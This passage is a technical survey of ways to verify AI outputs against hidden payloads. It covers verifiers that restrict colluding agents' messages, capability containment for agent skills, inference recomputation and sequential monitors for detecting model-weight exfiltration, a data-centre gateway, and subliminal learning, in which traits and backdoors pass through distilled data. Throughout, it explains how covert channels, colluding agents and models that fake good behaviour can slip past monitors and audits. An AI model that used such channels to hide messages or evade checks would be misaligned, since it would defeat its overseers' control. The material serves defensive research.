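Tailor's system applies several of these restrictions to AI agents that exchange messages and may be colluding. A small program, the verifier, sits between them and blocks every message that fails a check. Each message must follow an agreed policy, have a canonical form and include a digest that links it to the earlier messages. If several answers are equally good, the agent must choose between them using public random numbers that the agents can't control. The agent must also attach evidence, such as a zero-knowledge proof, that it produced the message by the agreed procedure.

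Tailor proves an upper bound on how much the accepted messages reveal about a hidden state S, such as a secret that one agent wants to pass to another:

I(S; T) ≤ Σ I(S; Zₜ) + Σ Rₜ.

Here I measures information in bits, and T is the full record of accepted messages. Zₜ is a restricted internal summary from which the agent must generate message t. Rₜ is an allowance for channels that the verifier does not fully control, such as timing and actions outside the conversation. All the information terms are conditional on what the agents may legitimately know, including the public random numbers. The information terms on the right are also conditional on the earlier messages.

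The bound assumes that the verifier works correctly and that no message can bypass it. It also assumes that the allowances are large enough, which the operator has to establish separately. If the operator allows one bit for timing but the agents can send three bits that way, the certified total is too low.

Tailor also proves that agents who may choose freely among M acceptable alternatives can reveal at least log₂ M bits, no matter how strict the format is. With four acceptable plans per message, ten messages can carry 20 bits, enough to identify one person in a million.

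To measure leakage, Tailor trained a decoder to guess the hidden state from the messages. The decoder's advantage is how much more often it is right than a baseline that always guesses the most common state. In synthetic tests with all the checks on, the advantage was zero. Tests with small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave mixed results. The table shows five of the six kinds of task.

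| Task | Decoder's advantage | Tasks completed exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 0.02 | 92% |
| Group decisions | 0.04 | 98% |
| Using tools | 0.13 | 60% |
| Planning | 0.35 | 67% |
| Negotiating | 0.35 | 84% |

If the secret were a fair coin toss, an advantage of 0.35 would mean guessing it correctly 85 percent of the time. Tailor attributes the weak results for planning to the larger number of acceptable choices, an explanation consistent with the lower bound.

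With no defence, the decoder's average advantage was 0.315. Among the simpler defences, recording the messages without blocking any made no difference, and paraphrasing them reduced the advantage only to 0.241. (A later section discusses signals that survive paraphrase.) A fixed schema on its own reduced it to zero. This is good evidence for fixed schemas, but it leaves unclear how much the proofs add in practice.

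A message with a full proof took a median of 27.5 seconds. Proving only every sixth message cut the median delay for the others to about a third of a millisecond, but left five in six without a proof. Tailor also ran a program that searched for better ways to collude. It achieved an advantage of only 0.05, which is hard to reconcile with its worst-case leakage estimate of 2.585 bits, the same as a free choice among six options.

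### Capability containment for agent skills

A buyer can similarly restrict an agent's actions. An agent skill, the kind of package Tencent's scanner examined in the previous section, may come with a list of the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or connecting to the internet. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) defines capability containment to mean that every capability a skill requests or uses during a session is on its list.

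Metere checks containment in three ways. One tool reads the skill's scripts without running them and lists every effect they could have. If a script can build and run new code, the tool treats it as able to do anything. A dispatcher between the language model and the computer refuses any call to a capability that isn't on the allowed list. This protection doesn't rely on the model behaving well, so Metere can treat the model as an adversary. Finally, Metere searches for any sequence of calls, up to a fixed length, that would change something without being logged.

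The dispatcher limits the covert capacity as well. If D is the set of declared capabilities and |D| is their number, each call has |D| + 1 possible outcomes, including refusal. The choice among them can carry at most

log₂(|D| + 1)

bits. For a skill with three capabilities, this is 2 bits per call.

Metere presents this as a limit on what a compromised model can leak through each call, but the limit covers only the model's choice of capability, not the details of the request. A web address with 100 freely chosen characters from a set of 64 could carry 600 bits. To limit leaks through these details, the operator would have to restrict the addresses, file names and other details in a call, which Metere suggests as a further step.

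In Metere's worked example, a skill downloads a web page, saves it and summarises it. The analysis found that the script wrote to a folder, although the skill's list of capabilities did not include writing. After the operator added it, a search of sessions with up to 100 calls found no unrecorded change. The method can therefore catch an out-of-date list, which is probably a common problem.

The released software passes its 53 tests, but it is simpler than the method in the example. It looks for known patterns in the scripts, so it can miss an effect written in an unfamiliar way, whereas Metere's proof assumes an analyser that never misses one. The search tries every sequence of calls. Metere considers this practical for up to ten capabilities and eight calls, or about 210 million sequences. With three capabilities and 100 calls, there would be about 10⁶⁰ sequences.

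The method assumes that the software running the skill is correct. It doesn't cover ordinary messages to the user, because they require no capability. A skill could still reveal a secret in its answer, give false information or persuade its user to approve a harmful request.

### Choices in the content

Someone who asks for a long report wants the author to make choices. Suppose an AI system reviews a company and finds 20 facts worth reporting, but the report has room for ten. The system can choose them in 184,756 ways, so even if the verifier fixes the wording and order of the facts, the selection can carry about 17.5 bits of hidden data.

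Anderson and Petitcolas describe a short story that carries a message in the places it mentions and their order. An author can tie the places so closely to the plot that a warden would have to rewrite the story to remove the message. The same is true of a new business plan, where the choice of supplier or launch date may affect the rest of the plan. To pick one canonical plan, the verifier would need to know which plans are equally good, and a buyer who knew that would have little need for the AI's advice.

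Even without a hidden message, the report may still serve its author's undeclared purpose. An AI can steer the company toward a certain supplier by arguing for that supplier openly or by leaving out a rival's lower price. A warden who rewrites the report but keeps its meaning will also keep the argument and the omission.

In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues published an experiment in which about 1,500 people wrote a short text on whether social media is good for society. Some had help from a language model that the researchers set up to favour one side. Those writers were more likely to support that side in their texts, and their answers to a later survey shifted towards it. The experiment shows that a model can influence people through ordinary, readable text, though it tested writing suggestions rather than finished reports.

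A buyer can reduce an AI's influence by asking for less text. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a "low-bandwidth Oracle", an AI that answers questions only by choosing from a short list. It can't add a persuasive argument, and people can consider beforehand what would happen if they followed each answer. But people have to write the list, so the AI can't suggest a plan none of them has thought of.

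## Recomputing an output from the declared model

A buyer who wants a long report leaves many choices to its author. If the author is a language model, almost all of those choices are determined by the model, its input and its random seed. A verifier who has all three can run the model again and check whether it produces the same text. Researchers call this inference verification (inference means running a trained model). It helps a buyer who trusts the model but not the computers it runs on.

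### How a model picks each word

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the logits into probabilities. A sampler then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Its random numbers come from a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a series. The same seed always gives the same series, so the same model, input and seed should give the same text.

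Rerunning the declared model on the same input may not reproduce its output exactly, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds that to 101. AI chips add many rounded numbers, in an order that depends on the type of chip and on how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different texts, although the model always took the token with the highest score.

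A two-token example shows how much freedom rounding differences leave a tampered server. Suppose the next word of a sentence about an invoice is "due" with probability 0.6 or "payable" with probability 0.4. One common sampler uses a seed to draw a number u between 0 and 1 and picks "due" if u is below 0.6. On a second machine, rounding gives "due" a probability of 0.5999. With the same seed, the machines disagree only if u falls between 0.5999 and 0.6, which happens about once in 10,000 draws. An honest server could then produce either word, so a tampered one could choose between them to send one hidden bit. For any other value of u, a verifier who knows the seed can predict the word.

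In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98 percent of tokens matched when a verifier recomputed them. The rest usually had only two or three candidates.

### A thief inside the server

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use recomputation to limit the theft of a model's weights. They consider an attacker who has taken over the server that runs a company's model and wants to smuggle the weights to an accomplice posing as a customer. The company can close or narrow many other routes, but the server has to send answers to customers, and those answers could carry out the weights a few bits at a time.

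They describe the contest as a game. The attacker receives a seed and n random bits, which stand for the weights, and writes a response meant to carry the bits. A warden who knows the seed accepts or rejects the response. If the warden accepts, the accomplice tries to recover all n bits. If the warden accepts only M different responses, the same kind of counting as in the previous section shows that the accomplice's chance of success is at most M / 2ⁿ, which is no better than guessing when M = 1.

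The company running the model logs every input, output and seed, and a separate verification server checks a random sample. The server feeds each sampled response to the model in full and computes in one pass which token the model would have chosen at each position, given the logged text before it. If the server generated a new response instead, one harmless difference would change the text after it. The single pass also typically processes three to ten times as many tokens per second as generation does.

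The software in their tests uses a different sampler from the one in the example. It adds a random number, derived from the seed, to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. The verifier repeats the addition, measures how far the logged token's total falls below the highest, and uses that gap to estimate how likely rounding was to produce the logged token. If this likelihood is above a chosen threshold, the token is "safe". If it is below, the token is "suspicious" when it is among the model's top eight or so before the random numbers are added, and "dangerous" otherwise.

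If A tokens would count as safe at a position, a thief can send at most log₂ A bits there. A suspicious token can carry 3 bits, and a dangerous one can carry about 17 because the vocabulary has roughly 150,000 tokens.

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real conversations. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they cut the information a thief could send to less than 0.5 percent of the theoretical maximum, while the verifier wrongly classed about one honest token in 10,000 as dangerous. If a server sends out roughly a terabyte a day, the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model rises from about a day to more than 200 days.

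Both times are lower limits. The thief could finish in a day only by sending what looked like random tokens, which even a simple filter would detect, and in 200 days only by exploiting every near-tie perfectly. The actual slowdown for a careful thief could therefore be larger or smaller than 200 times.

The limit also assumes that the logs are complete, the verification server is honest, the thief cannot predict which responses the server will check, and there is no other way to send data out, such as through the timing of the answers. The thief must have no influence over the seed, because someone who can choose the seed can send a message through that choice while every token still passes the check.

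Rinberg and colleagues prove a tighter limit that holds if the accomplice doesn't know the seed and some further conditions are met. Under this limit, a response with two acceptable tokens at 2 percent of positions and one everywhere else can carry at most about 0.02 bits per token. They caution that a thief might find prompts that produce many more near-ties.

### Checking what a provider really runs

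Customers can use the same comparison to find out whether a provider runs the model it advertises. A provider might save money by storing the weights less precisely, for example in 4 bits each instead of 16. Karvonen and colleagues measure the deviation at each token as

δ = (ℓᵥ + T·gᵥ) − (ℓ꜀ + T·g꜀),

where v is the token the verifier would pick and c is the one the provider returned. For each token, ℓ is the logit and g is the random number from the seed. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the text is. If the two tokens are the same, δ is zero. A δ of 0.01 is a near-tie that rounding could easily reverse, while a δ of 3 is hard to explain that way.

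Even a provider using 4-bit weights returns the expected token most of the time, so the verifier has to average δ over many tokens. About 300 tokens were enough to distinguish 4-bit weights from the original weights almost perfectly. The verifier typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, in which the provider compressed only the model's working memory of the conversation. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was hard to distinguish from the legitimate differences between two types of chip, but the verifier could detect it when using the same hardware and software as the provider.

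Karvonen and colleagues also tested a version that compares compressed copies of the model's internal values, which detected 4-bit weights from two tokens. It is much less useful against hidden messages, because it shows only that the model processed the text. A provider could write any text, run the genuine model over it and submit the matching values. The verifier needs the seed to show that the model chose the words.

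### Watching a server continuously

At a rate of one false flag per 10,000 tokens, 250 responses, which can contain 70,000 tokens, would give about seven false flags. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the three-class rule with an alarm at the first dangerous token. It raised an alarm on nearly every honest run of 250 responses. It also missed every thief who lacked the seed, because those thieves used only tokens that the model had ranked highly. Rinberg and colleagues left operators to decide when to raise an alarm, so this result counts against one way of using their scores, which may still work well if used differently.

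Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues combine weak evidence from many responses instead. They first use trusted responses to find an upper limit q on how often an honest response contains a mismatch of a certain size. The evidence starts at 1, and after each new response the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the response contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The monitor sets λ, which controls how strongly it reacts, before it sees the response.

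If q is 0.1 and λ is 5, a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and a response without one halves it. If an honest server produces mismatches at the rate q, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence does not tend to grow. By a theorem of Jean Ville, the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. The full method averages seven such totals, for mismatches of different sizes, and raises the alarm when the average reaches 200. With an allowance for a badly estimated q, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 percent. The operator has to estimate q again if the model, the equipment or the typical prompts change.

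The test used 1,000 simulated runs of 250 responses for each kind of theft. A thief with the seed can restrict the message to near-ties, where mismatches look like rounding, but a thief without it can't tell which mismatches will look that way. For a thief with the seed, the table shows the fastest of the three rates tested.

| Model | Without the seed: median responses before the alarm | With the seed: bits sent per token | With the seed: runs that raised an alarm |
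|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The monitor caught every thief who lacked the seed and raised no false alarms on honest runs. How well it caught thieves who had the seed depended on how noisy the model was. OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which use only some of their parameters for each token, produced three to four times as many honest mismatches as the other two models, which made the thief harder to detect.

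At 0.03 bits per token, an undetected thief on Qwen3-30B-A3B would send about 2,100 bits in 250 responses. That is a negligible part of a terabyte of weights but enough for eight 256-bit encryption keys. Recomputation therefore protects much better against large thefts than against short messages, and many payloads are short.

### What a cryptographic proof costs

The verifier needs the weights, the full input and the seed to recompute an answer. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that a customer of a company that keeps its model secret never has these. The company could instead commit to its model once and attach to each answer a zero-knowledge proof that this model produced it.

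Such proofs used to take far too long. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, takes 388 seconds to prove one run of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proves a run of 4,096 tokens through the larger Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on a single chip. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation and costs 6.4 cents for a request of that length. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge and would gradually reveal secret weights, so Solberg recommends them for models whose weights are public.

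Anthropic's FlashProve, also from 2026, does hide the weights. According to Solberg, it handles a model with 400 billion parameters at about 111 tokens per second on one H100 chip. Song puts its proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to read the same text. But FlashProve doesn't check the random choice of tokens, which a tampered server could use to hide a message.

Sable checks the choice of tokens. It also replaces the model's rounded arithmetic with whole-number calculations that give the same result on every machine, so the seed and input allow only one output and the choice of tokens can't carry hidden data. The whole-number model doesn't exactly match the original, though. For Qwen2.5-32B, the two agree on the most likely next token at only 86.3 percent of positions. Anyone with the weights could also recompute such a model's output exactly, without a proof.

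Where recomputation is possible, it takes far less work than other methods of verification. Checking a finished response takes less computation than writing it, so a verifier who checks one response in 1,000 adds less than 0.1 percent to the computation needed to run the model.

Some newer proofs save time by checking only a sample of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI*, the server commits to all the model's internal values and then reveals those along a path through the network, which takes milliseconds. Song's method works with a company's existing servers and checks randomly chosen pieces of their work. Under its default settings, a provider could replace almost half the tokens in every response and still pass. That may be enough to catch a provider who secretly switches to a cheaper model, but the replaced tokens could carry a large payload.

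### A gateway for a whole data centre

In a treaty between states, the suspect may be the owner of the entire data centre. The owner has to show that the AI chips did only the declared work, without letting the verifier see the data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that would handle all traffic between the chips and the outside world.

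The gateway first acts as an active warden. It overwrites the fields in each packet's header that the sender can fill freely, replacing their contents with random numbers. So that neither side can choose these numbers, each commits to one of its own, both reveal them, and the gateway combines the two. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most messages hidden in their timing.

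A second processor computes a digest of the contents and sends only the digest to the verifier. The owner stores the contents. Later the verifier picks some digests, and the owner must supply the matching data to a secure facility, where computers repeat the calculation without showing the data to the verifier.

Glass splitters copy the light in the optical cables, so each side can check what the other's equipment sends without being able to interfere with it. The two sides therefore never have to trust the same processor in the gateway. The builders of information barriers never solved the problem of authenticating a device that both sides had to trust, and this design avoids it.

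The verifier doesn't have to check every record. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.001 and k = 3,200, the formula gives 96 percent, regardless of total traffic. But it assumes that a check always recognises a false record, and a single odd token is weak evidence. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that if 1 percent of messages carry hidden data, 460 checks give a 99 percent chance of including at least one. A verifier who needs 100 such messages to be sure would have to make 12,460 checks. Random checks will also almost certainly miss a payload that fits in one message, just as random tests miss a rare trigger.

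The gateway can't remove messages hidden in the model's choice of tokens. From the results on Qwen3-30B-A3B, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token would survive recomputation. A data centre with 200,000 chips, each writing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

At that rate, a one-terabyte model would leak out in under three days. The verifier tolerates the same fraction of hidden data as in the 200-day estimate, but this data centre sends out far more text. By comparison, faked hardware failures would leak about a thousand bits a day.

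Operators could reduce the leak by making the model's arithmetic repeatable. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt with the same seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times, and the answers branched at about 5 percent of the points they reached. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own machine, only 0.2 percent of points branched. Much of the variation therefore comes from how large services run their models. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek has published software that removes this variation, apparently with little loss of speed. The owner could also log which requests the chips processed together, so the verifier could repeat the calculation on identical hardware.

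Nobody has yet built the gateway. Its designers expect a demonstration device to take a small team of engineers a few months. They would also need to make sure the data centre has no other link to the outside, including through radio signals or changes in its power use.

### When the declared model writes the payload

Rinberg and colleagues concede that their scheme offers no defence if the model itself is meant to reveal the weights. The same limit applies to any other payload, because recomputation can show that nobody tampered with an output but cannot detect a payload that the declared model would write anyway.

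A matching output doesn't rule out a backdoor that the declared model itself wrote. If the model that wrote the invoice library has a hidden tendency to put backdoors in financial software, a verifier who runs it with the same prompt and seed will get the same backdoor, and every token will match. Rebuilding a program from tampered source code misses the tampering for the same reason. The buyer would also have to vet the model, and some backdoors in models may be undetectable.

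A match is still useful if someone later finds a backdoor in the library, because the buyer then knows that the backdoor came from the model or its prompt rather than from the server. The prompt is in the log, so an investigator can check it for instructions that the buyer never gave.

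## Hidden signals in AI-generated training data

Even if recomputation confirms that the declared model wrote a dataset, the dataset may pass on one of that model's traits to a model trained on it. Suppose the company from the first section trains its own invoice-reading model (the student) on 10,000 examples that a larger AI (the teacher) wrote, a process called distillation. A reviewer could confirm that all the examples are correct and still miss something in them that changes how the student behaves on other subjects.

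### The owl experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed this with lists of numbers in *Subliminal Learning*. They gave a teacher model a system prompt (standing instructions given before a conversation) saying that it loved owls, and had it continue number sequences such as "285, 574, 384". They filtered out every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned (further trained) a student model on the rest. The student began as a copy of the teacher's underlying model and never saw the instruction about owls.

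The work appeared in Nature in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student named its teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for a student whose teacher had no favourite. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) put the increase for owls at 48 percentage points.

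Traits also passed through code and step-by-step maths solutions. One teacher was misaligned, meaning it gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. A student trained on its number sequences did the same, although the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Another student became misaligned after training on a misaligned teacher's maths solutions, although a filter had kept only correct and harmless ones. Students of ordinary teachers did not become misaligned.

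Cloud and colleagues then looked for the traits in the data. They asked language models to classify it, put examples in a model's prompt to see whether the traits would emerge, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the traits.

### Why the starting point matters

Number sequences from GPT-4.1 nano passed its preferences to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, but not to Qwen2.5, a model from a different company. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o also passed preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version.

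In Cloud and colleagues' explanation, training a teacher model to prefer owls changes its weights, which slightly alters everything it writes, including numbers. A student that started from the same weights as the teacher can imitate those differences most easily by changing its weights in a similar way, so it also acquires the preference for owls.

They proved this for a single small training step. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, gives a form of the argument that is easy to follow. Let Δ be the small change in the teacher's weights. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. To shrink the squared difference, the student moves its weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

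Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

A square is never negative, so the step can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the training data are about. If the overlap is zero, the step may not move the student toward the teacher either, so the theorem doesn't establish how much of a trait will pass. A student that started from other weights differs from the teacher in many other ways, and correcting those differences won't necessarily move it toward a preference for owls.

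Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the connection between owls and certain numbers comes from their meaning. For example, a cat-loving model might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. If meaning explains the connection, random noise in the weights should weaken it. They added the same noise to teacher and student, and subliminal learning grew 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model. This suggests that the connections are largely accidents of the weights, which only a model with the same accidents can pick up.

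### A payload that depends on the learner

A supplier may pass on a trait without knowing that its model has it. A trait passed on by accident is not strictly a payload, but it does the same harm to the company's model as one sent through this channel by an attacker.

Whether a dataset transmits a trait also depends on the model trained on it. The same numbers can give one model a preference for owls and leave another unchanged, so a certificate that the data hides no trait would have to specify the model to be trained. The buyer has one advantage over a warden who reads prisoners' letters, because it knows at least one of the receivers, the model it plans to train. But the certificate might not hold for a model the buyer trains next year.

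A model can pass on conditional behaviours as well as simple preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model had learned to behave differently when a prompt met a certain condition. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences showed the behaviour on 23.5 percent of prompts that met the condition and on none of the others, although neither the condition nor the behaviour appeared in the data. The transfer was partial and depended heavily on the training set-up, but it shows that a backdoor can spread from one model to another through data that do not contain its trigger.

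### How brittle is the effect?

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the trait mostly disappears if the system prompt changes between training and testing. The researchers trained one Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that loved wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers about animals when tested with that prompt, but in only 0.9 percent with Qwen's usual prompt. This makes accidental transfer less likely to matter in practice, but it makes testing harder, because the system prompt works like a trigger and a buyer who tests with the wrong one will miss the trait.

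LoRA, the method in the title of Nief and colleagues' paper, trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They saw no transfer when they trained all the weights. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher. The fully trained student named the cat as its favourite animal 3 percent of the time, while a student with the smallest possible LoRA addition did so 87 percent of the time. But full training also passed on the trait with far more data. In general, measures that hold a model close to its original weights made the transfer stronger, including some that developers use to prevent unwanted side effects.

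### Rewriting and filtering the data

An active warden might have a trusted model paraphrase the examples before training. Gisler and colleagues showed that the paraphrasing model can add a trait of its own. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects. A second model discarded any paraphrase that did not closely preserve the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. A student trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases was more likely to choose its teacher's animal than a student of a neutral teacher was, by 19.1 percentage points for dolphins and 11.1 points for eagles. The effects were below 3 points for elephants and wolves, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant.

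The student models learned the preference even from sentences that contradicted it. When the teacher model that preferred dolphins faithfully reworded insults about dolphins, its student still favoured dolphins by 18.1 points more than the neutral teacher's student did. Since the meaning was fixed, the signal must lie almost entirely in the choice of words.

Data attribution uses the model's own training mathematics to estimate how much each example contributed to a given behaviour, without judging what the example means, so that developers can remove the worst examples. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested three such methods on preferences for three animals in each of three models. The best method worked well for dogs on a Qwen model, where the top-ranked tenth of the tokens produced as strong a preference as the whole dataset,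 but less well for elephants on the same model. When the researchers scored whole examples instead of single tokens, most results on an OLMo model were no better than chance. They found no consistent explanation for the differences.

Masking the tokens on which teachers with different favourites would disagree usually worked better, but it requires building the other teachers. Attribution also starts from a known behaviour, so it can't help a buyer who doesn't know what payload to look for.

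### Finding a trait that nobody has named

In September 2026, Hu, Koyejo and Potts, in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, described a way to search a dataset before training on it. If a system prompt gave the teacher its trait, the buyer can look for the prompt that makes the data most likely. For a prompt s, the average surprise of the data is

L(s) = H + D(P‖Pₛ),

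where H is the same for every s, and D is the relative entropy between the teacher's outputs and those the model would write under s. It is smallest when s is the teacher's real prompt.

Nobody can try every prompt, so the researchers' method first finds a string of numbers that works like a prompt, then has the model put it into words. In 18 of 20 runs, the result named the right animal. One recovered prompt described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". The method also worked on datasets from which the student had learned nothing. It was much less reliable when the researchers had given the teacher its trait by altering its internal activity instead of its prompt. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the data are clean.

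Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, published a method in October that also works without knowing the trait. It needs several datasets on different tasks from the same teacher. The buyer trains a separate copy of the student on each and records how the weights change. A trait of the teacher should change them in much the same way every time, while the skills differ from task to task. With invented numbers for three datasets, the comparison might look like this:

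| Part of the change | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Mean | Variance | Mean divided by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 50 |
| Skill | 2 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 10.7 | 0.56 |

The skill dominates the average change, but dividing by the variance makes the trait stand out. For real models, the method does this for all directions at once by computing S⁻¹m, where m is the mean change and S is the covariance matrix. Egan and colleagues prove that the result points close to the trait's direction if the trait passes much more consistently than any skill and varies independently of the skills.

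Researchers tested the method on a Qwen model with ten tasks, including number sequences, lists of minerals and news summaries. They computed the direction for the animal preference from nine tasks and removed it from a student trained on the tenth. The preference disappeared without harming performance on the task. Pushing the model far in the same direction made it mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which a buyer could use to identify the trait.

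Egan and colleagues call this method screening because it always returns some direction, whether or not a trait exists. They argue that if the method misses a trait because the trait is inconsistent, the student would not show it reliably either. This argument is less reassuring for a backdoor, which may need to work only once. They leave such conditional traits to future work, and their experiments covered only animal preferences on one model.

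### Do any of the remedies certify the data?

None of the proposed remedies can certify that a dataset carries no hidden trait. The Nature paper and Gisler and colleagues both recommend tracking where the data came from, but this can certify only the data's origin. Recomputing the data could expose a secret instruction telling the teacher model to love owls, but not a trait in the teacher's weights.

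To find a trait of that kind, the buyer would have to examine the teacher model. This can be far easier than examining its data, since a preference that is invisible in a list of numbers may be obvious when the buyer asks the model about animals. But the buyer has to think of the right question, and Cloud and colleagues warn that a model that fakes good behaviour may pass the examination. Some backdoors in models are also provably undetectable.

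Training the student from a different base model than the teacher's reduces the risk, and early results suggested that it nearly eliminated it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, later found that weaker transfer still occurs between models that share almost nothing. They trained many small students on number sequences and counted how many developed a stronger preference than every control student.

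| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Most gains between unrelated models were small, but the largest was 61 points, for a pair with different starting weights and data order. Using an unrelated teacher gave even less protection when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of from finished text. With this method, the student gained more from the unrelated teacher than from one built on its own base model in 13 of 30 pairs of different models.

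A buyer can also spread the risk over several suppliers. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) train one model on each supplier's dataset and have the models write new training examples together. In one version, each possible next word gets the lowest probability any model gives it, and the probabilities are then rescaled. If two models give "owl" probabilities of 0.3 and 0.01, it gets 0.01 before rescaling. In their experiments, the method reduced unwanted behaviour while preserving the skill the datasets shared. It assumes that more suppliers teach the skill than share any one unwanted trait, which could fail if they all generate their data with the same popular model.

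The buyer can also test the finished student, which may reveal traits from sources nobody suspected. The test has to cover more than the teacher's own trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that a teacher told to like emerald could raise its student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75.3 percent of the paper's 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's. Feng and colleagues found students that answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal but kept mentioning the teacher's animal in everyday answers, so they recommend asking both direct and everyday questions.

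Some traits may go undetected by all of these checks. In a small network built for the purpose, Madl could predict transfer almost perfectly before training, but found no screen that worked for language models. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong, passed to student models at about 63 percent of the teacher's strength, and none of the four audits Madl tried detected it. For traits like this, Madl recommends controlling which teachers and training processes a developer uses, because checks on the finished model can miss them.

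## Checking chip designs and biological designs

AI systems also design physical objects, such as chips and proteins. The buyer has to check both the design file and the object made from it, because a manufacturer can add a payload to a clean design.

### Trojans in the design

A hardware Trojan is a payload in a chip, usually a small circuit or alteration that makes the chip give wrong results or leak secrets under some condition. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) considers Trojans that a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) might add. The buyer of a ready-made processor has more parties to worry about. *COVERT* (2026) points out that anyone involved in designing or making the processor could have altered it, and that the buyer sees little of either process.

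Suppose an AI system designs a chip for the invoice company. It writes the design in a hardware description language, and other software turns that into a network of logic gates and then into a layout for the foundry. Engineers can use equivalence checking to prove that two of these versions compute the same function. The tool uses a solver to check whether any input makes their outputs differ. By reasoning about the gates, the solver can rule out a difference on all 2¹²⁸ possible inputs to a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers. It would therefore catch a trigger that someone added while one version was being turned into the other.

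If the AI put the Trojan in the first version, both versions contain it and the check passes. Cyberagentur's *OevIT Vorstudien Los 4 Lieferketten* (2026), a German study of supply chains, therefore also lists checks of security properties and of the circuit's structure. Checking security properties gives a proof, but only of the properties somebody wrote down. One such property might be that a stored key never influences an output pin, which is the non-interference rule applied to a chip. A structural check looks for suspicious parts, such as gates that almost never affect the result, but finding one is only a reason to look more closely.

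According to the *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026), engineers may already spend 80 percent of their design effort on verification, mostly to find ordinary bugs. That share will grow as AI produces designs faster.

### Trojans in the finished chip

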